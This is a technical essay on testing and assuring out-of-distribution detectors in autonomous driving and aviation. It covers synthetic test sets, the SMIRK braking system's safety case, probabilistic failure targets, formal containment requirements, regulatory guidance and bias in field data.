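A synthetic test can contain only what its designers, or the data behind their generator, suggest. Loiseau and colleagues' 42 objects include a dolphin, a koala and a toilet, but no loose tyre, ladder or fallen branch. They also include a baby, although Cityscapes already has a class for people. Chan and colleagues removed photographs of children from an older test set because of this kind of overlap.

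The same limit applies to weather. Fishyscapes adds synthetic fog to its scenes with pasted objects, and Xia and colleagues found that detectors worked fairly well in real fog. The detectors did much worse in sandstorms, blizzards and rain, which the fog test could not have shown.

Regularly adding new objects to the test is a partial check. Blum and colleagues planned to add objects from the web every three months and asked developers to submit finished programs, so that they could test each program on objects collected after its submission. But people still choose the keywords for the web search, so they may miss some kinds of object. To look for these gaps, a tester can compare the list of objects with incident records, or ask a separate team to write its own list and count how many of its items are missing from the first. A large number would show that the test is too narrow, but a small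 number wouldn't rule this out, because both teams may overlook the same things.

### The case for synthetic tests

Real test sets have most of these problems too, and synthetic tests have advantages that real events can't have. A tester can change one thing at a time, for example by varying only the size of the dog in a street scene. The tester can also repeat exactly the same scenes after the developers fix a fault.

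The labels are often more certain too, because the tester put the object there. They can still be wrong, as when snow in a generated scene covers a pavement that the label map still marks as pavement. For simpler data, Steinbuss and Böhm's generators provide the densities of both ordinary points and outliers, so the tester can calculate the density ratio that an ideal detector would use. The tester can then work out how many of a detector's errors are avoidable, which isn't possible with a real test set.

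Synthetic tests are also fast. Loiseau and colleagues found that about 500 generated images gave a stable estimate of how well synthetic and real accuracy agreed, and their generator took about four seconds to make each image. They suggest using such tests to filter out weak models before collecting real data. This is sensible because the better synthetic tests separate good models from bad ones fairly well, even when the error rates they give are wrong. The developer can then save the few real OOD events for measuring the miss rate of the remaining detectors.

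## What a safety case can claim for a detector

Even a miss rate measured on real OOD events doesn't show how much harm a detector prevents. Developers connect the two in a safety case. Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, define a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment.

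For the European sign detector, the hazard might be that the car misreads a sign missing from the model's list and drives too fast. The developers claim that the detector flags at least 95% of unlisted signs, and that the car then slows down. Their evidence is a test in which the detector flagged all 59 unlisted signs in a random sample. They also assume that the sample represents the signs the car will meet, that people labelled it correctly and that slowing down is safe. If any of these assumptions is false, the claim may be false even though the test result is correct.

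Hodge and colleagues want developers to set measurable requirements for detectors, with a target detection rate and false alarm rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". This is better, but the numbers have no definite meaning until the developers also say which OOD inputs they apply to. The European sign detector caught 85% or 45% of OOD inputs depending on the mix of rainy images and unlisted signs, so it could pass or fail a requirement to detect 80% of OOD inputs at a stated false alarm rate. The developers can prevent this by fixing the proportions in the requirement or setting a separate rate for each kind of input.

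### SMIRK, a braking system with a published safety case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for a machine-learning component that includes an OOD detector. SMIRK is an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a driving simulator. Its developers identified two hazards. The car may fail to brake for a pedestrian, or it may brake when no pedestrian is in its path, which they call ghost braking. They judged that a driver could usually brake for a pedestrian the system missed, but could do almost nothing about ghost braking.

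The OOD detector is there to prevent ghost braking. SMIRK makes its decision in four steps:

1. The radar finds an object that the car will hit in less than four seconds.
2. A YOLOv5 model checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian.
3. If it finds one, the OOD detector checks that part of the image.
4. If the detector accepts it and the object passes some common-sense rules, the car brakes.

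When the detector flags an object, the car therefore does not brake for it, and SMIRK ignores that object in all later frames. If the detector wrongly flags a real pedestrian, the driver may have to prevent the collision alone.

**The detector.** SMIRK uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. The compression removes about 97% of the data, so the network has to rely on patterns it learned from its training images, and it tends to reconstruct unfamiliar objects badly. If $x_i$ is one of the $n$ values in the image and $\hat{x}_i$ is its reconstruction, the score is the mean squared error:

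$$S(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2$$

The detector flags an object if the score exceeds 0.004. Borg and colleagues chose this threshold so that the detector would flag roughly as many validation images as there were outliers in the validation set. The threshold therefore depends on the share of outliers they put in that set, which may not match the share of strange objects on a road.

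SMIRK's developers first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but the background hid the difference between a pedestrian and a simple shape. They then switched to the part of the image inside YOLOv5's bounding box, stretched to a standard size. The choice of outliers thus affected the detector's design as well as its test results. The detector was also unreliable at close range, so SMIRK uses it only for objects at least 10 metres away.

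The simulator produced 4,928 scenarios with eight human figures, who crossed the road or walked along it at various speeds and distances. Another 100 scenarios showed the outliers, which were a sphere, a cube, a cone, a pyramid and a cylinder. Each shape crossed the road at a right angle and a fixed speed. The simulator also supplied exact labels for every image.

The operational design domain (ODD) is a rural road in clear daylight with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Borg and colleagues' summary of the ODD excludes all other objects, but they also describe the shapes as things that could appear within it. It is therefore unclear whether a cube on the road is inside the ODD.

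They used different figures and shapes at each stage. The developers worked with cylinders and tested the system on spheres and cones. A separate team then verified it using cubes and pyramids, along with a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. The verification results were:

| Measure | Requirement | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
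| Correct detections, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |

SMIRK could not meet the limit on false positives without the detector. With it, the system rejected every cube and pyramid. But the detector also rejected 2,762 images in which YOLOv5 had correctly found a pedestrian within 50 metres. This raised the number of missed pedestrians within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972.

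In Borg and colleagues' breakdown by type of pedestrian, 2,546 of the 2,762 rejected images, or 92%, were of the construction worker. If he appears in about a third of the images within 50 metres, as the matching scenarios suggest, SMIRK missed him in about 8% of the images that show him. That is above the 7% limit, although the verification set as a whole meets it. Borg and colleagues checked the limit separately for children, for whom the miss rate was 0.81%, but the same check for the construction worker would probably have failed.

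Whether these rejections were mistakes depends on the definition of OOD. The developers had trained the detector on people in casual and business clothes, so the detector could be right to treat a construction worker as unfamiliar. But he is a pedestrian inside the ODD, and the car has to brake for him. In the earlier test, where the figures wore casual and business casual clothes, the same detector rejected only 20 correctly found pedestrians within 80 metres.

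The final tests ran the whole system. SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios with pedestrians and avoided a collision in 23. It never braked in the 13 scenarios with shapes, or when the testers repeated them with small random changes. But these scenarios contained only four kinds of shape, all from the simulator's catalogue, and the tests included no deer, scarecrow or life-size poster of a person. Even if the four kinds had been a random sample of the objects a car might meet, the zero-miss rule would support an average detection rate of only 47% across kinds.

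Borg and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits. They say nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle and that they haven't systematically analysed how the safety case would carry over to one. Apart from moving clouds, the simulated scenes barely vary, and they contain only scripted objects. Borg and colleagues leave open how to specify which non-pedestrian objects such data should include. All the shapes also had the same simple radar signature, and more realistic signatures might have changed the results. The safety case therefore supports a claim about a few plain shapes in one simulator, which is much narrower than the written requirement to reject input that doesn't resemble the training data.

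### How a detection rate relaxes the requirement on the model

SMIRK's developers set separate limits for false positives and missed pedestrians. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues instead combine a model's failure rate and its detectors' results into one probability of a dangerous failure (*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, 2022).

Their example is a car that has to recognise stop signs on public roads in Germany. A dangerous failure occurs if the model overlooks a stop sign and the system gives no warning. The target is a probability of at most 0.002, with 99.99% confidence. The calculation uses four quantities:

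- $p$ is an upper limit on the model's failure rate, from tests on German roads.
- $u$ is the probability that someone uses the system outside its intended scope, for example in France.
- $d$ is the share of the model's failures that a detector catches within the scope.
- $g$ is the share of out-of-scope uses that a detector catches.

Kläs and colleagues assume that the model always fails outside its scope, because nobody can test it on a representative sample of everything out there. The target then requires

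$$p\,(1-u-d) + u\,(1-g) \le 0.002$$

An exact version would add the product $ud$ inside the first bracket, but here it is only 0.00015. Solving for $p$ gives the highest failure rate that the model may have in testing:

| What the calculation includes | $u$ | $d$ | $g$ | Highest allowed $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use within the scope only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0020 |
| Some use outside the scope | 0.0005 | 0 | 0 | 0.0015 |
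| The same, with a detector for the model's failures | 0.0005 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.0021 |
| The same, with a GPS check as well | 0.0005 | 0.30 | 0.495 | 0.0025 |

The value of 0.30 comes from a test on 100,000 images of stop signs. A model with a failure rate of 0.002 overlooks about 200 of them, and in the example the detector catches 85 of these failures, or 42.5%. With a sample of 200, however, this result supports a claim of only 30% at 99.99% confidence. For the GPS check, Kläs and colleagues assume that half of all out-of-scope uses occur outside Germany and that GPS detects 99% of those, so $g$ is 0.495.

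Errors in the test labels can cancel the benefit. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, then in the worst case each wrong label hides a dangerous failure. The allowed failure rate then drops from 0.0025 to 0.0015, a loss as large as the gain from both detectors.

The value of 0.30 applies on the road only if the failures there resemble those in the test. Suppose half of the 200 test failures involve blurred signs, of which the detector catches 80, and half involve signs partly covered by stickers, of which it catches 5. If nine in ten failures on the road involve stickers and the rest involve blur, the detector catches only 12.5% of them. Without the GPS check, a model that just meets the 0.0021 limit (0.00214 before rounding) could then have a probability of dangerous failure of about 0.0024, nearly a fifth above the target. The 99.99% confidence allows only for chance variation in a random sample,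 not for differences between the test failures and those on the road.

The value of $u$ also depends partly on expert judgement. If the true value were 0.002 instead of 0.0005, and no detector caught any of the out-of-scope use, that use would take up the whole target even if the model made no errors within its scope.

OOD detectors are harder to include in the calculation. The rate of 0.30 is for catching the model's errors, which testers can count when they have correct labels. Kläs and colleagues see no reasonable way to justify a similar rate for advanced detectors of out-of-scope inputs, because developers have no representative sample of such inputs. They recommend using these detectors as a last line of defence, but consider it questionable to include them. They do include GPS, because developers can estimate how often cars leave Germany and how reliably GPS detects this.

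Suppose a developer ignored this advice and set $g$ to 0.95, the result of a benchmark test. The allowed failure rate would rise to 0.0028. If the detector missed every out-of-scope input in real use, the probability of a dangerous failure could reach about 0.0025.

### Requirements as containment between sets

One way to avoid naming a distribution of OOD inputs is to state which inputs the detector may accept. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, propose two requirements of this kind. Let $A$ be the set of inputs that the detector accepts, $H$ the operational domain that people have specified, and $K$ the set of inputs on which the model is certain of its answer. The requirements are

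$$A \subseteq H \qquad\text{and}\qquad A \subseteq K$$

If the specification excludes snow, the detector must flag every snowy image, however rare snow is. A single accepted snowy image shows that the detector fails this requirement. Developers can check the two requirements separately, but they still need a limit on false alarms, because a detector that flags everything satisfies both.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that formal proof can be difficult, so they suggest statistical tests. To check $A \subseteq H$, developers could use all the data that a fleet with the same sensor setup records in a year, including data from outside the domain. A manufacturer could collect this data by first selling the sensors as part of a driver-assistance feature. Owners would drive in many kinds of conditions, and the manufacturer could later add self-driving for a narrower domain.

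Checking $A \subseteq K$ requires judging certainty without relying on the model's own confidence, which may be too high. Cheng and colleagues suggest checking whether the model's answer is correct and running the model on slightly altered copies of the input.

These tests can disprove containment but can't prove it. If the detector flags all 2,995 images in a random sample from outside $H$, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that it flags at least 99.9% of such images. That claim applies only to the conditions the fleet met that year, so the developer again has to argue that future conditions will be similar. Containment still makes the requirement clearer, because it defines what the detector should do with every input, including those the test doesn't cover.

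The method also needs a domain that the detector can recognise. Cheng and colleagues point out that a detector is unlikely to tell a street in Munich from one in another German city, so they recommend defining the domain by features such as the weather. When location matters, a developer can add a GPS check, as in the stop-sign example.

Ryan and McDermid have a more basic concern about $H$. People write the operational domain in terms that make sense to them, but a model may fail under quite different conditions. They show a mural on a building that a YOLOv5 model labelled as a bus, a mistake people might not make. Fog, on the other hand, may be harder for people than for the model. They warn that relying too much on the human description can create false confidence. They propose probing the model to find out where it works, but aren't sure how feasible this is. The requirement $A \subseteq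 K$ partly addresses their concern, because the detector would have to flag the mural if the model were unreliable on it, even on an approved road in good weather.

### What current guidance asks for

SMIRK's developers followed the University of York's AMLAS guidance for machine learning in autonomous systems. Borg and colleagues describe it as having six stages and requiring 34 pieces of documentation. For deployment, developers must argue that the system monitors erroneous inputs and outputs sufficiently and responds to them acceptably. SMIRK's developers cite the OOD detector for both claims, and the acceptable response is to leave the braking to the driver. They also had to predict and record the system's likely errors, including the autoencoder's poor results at close range. Kläs and colleagues note that AMLAS treats testing and run-time uncertainty estimation as separate activities,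 without specifying how they combine to meet a numerical safety target.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) describes properties of AI systems that manufacturers can use to support a claim that there is no unreasonable risk. It doesn't focus on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. The August 2024 draft has sections on metrics and threshold design, deriving safety requirements, and data.

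EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published the second issue of its concept paper on AI as guidance for systems that assist people or work with them. According to *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025), the certification guidance requires the system to monitor environmental conditions during operation, and developers to check whether these conditions match the training distribution.

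EASA has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07), which are meant to support the EU's AI Act and provide a general framework for aviation. A second proposal was due in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

Developers still have to design a test based on such guidance. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA's framework sets high-level objectives but gives limited guidance on turning assumptions about operation into evidence about the AI component. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* also says that several areas need more research to find practical ways of meeting the objectives. Borg and colleagues similarly note that automotive standards leave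 each organisation to decide how to collect evidence and argue that it is sufficient. A developer who agrees to monitor for OOD inputs therefore has to justify which inputs count as OOD and how many the detector may miss.

### Evidence from operation

Hodge and colleagues want developers to maintain the safety case after release. The system should keep checking whether it meets its requirements and log any violation that would invalidate the argument. Operation can provide evidence that no simulator can, because the inputs come from the conditions in which the system is used.

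A running system usually has no correct answers to compare its outputs with. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, try to work around this by training a monitor before release. In their example, they add haze and blur to photographs of German road signs and measure a classifier's accuracy at each combination of strengths. They label each set of images with a safety level based on that accuracy, which might be normal operation above 90% and an emergency stop below 20%. They then train the monitor, a second model, to predict the level from an image.

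The monitor can then flag the classifier as probably unreliable without identifying the sign. But it learns only from the kinds of damage the developers thought to simulate, so its log may not show other causes of failure.

The evidence a miss leaves depends on the system. If SMIRK's detector accepted a cube that YOLOv5 had mistaken for a pedestrian, the car would normally brake and the driver would notice. If the European sign detector accepts an unlisted sign, the car may continue at the wrong speed, and unless someone complains or there is an accident, nothing in the log distinguishes that moment from ordinary driving.

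Field records can make a detector look much better than it is because they omit misses that nobody reports. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 OOD inputs in a year. The detector flags 900 and misses 100, and drivers report problems after five of the misses. The records then contain 905 events, and the detection rate calculated from them is 99.4%, when the true rate is 90%. If a software update reduces the true rate to 50% and drivers still report one miss in twenty, the calculated rate falls only to 95%.

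Developers can reduce this bias by choosing which data to save without using the detector's score. For example, the car could record a scene at random times and whenever the driver takes over or two sensors disagree. But drivers and other sensors may miss the same inputs as the detector, and random recordings will contain few rare events.
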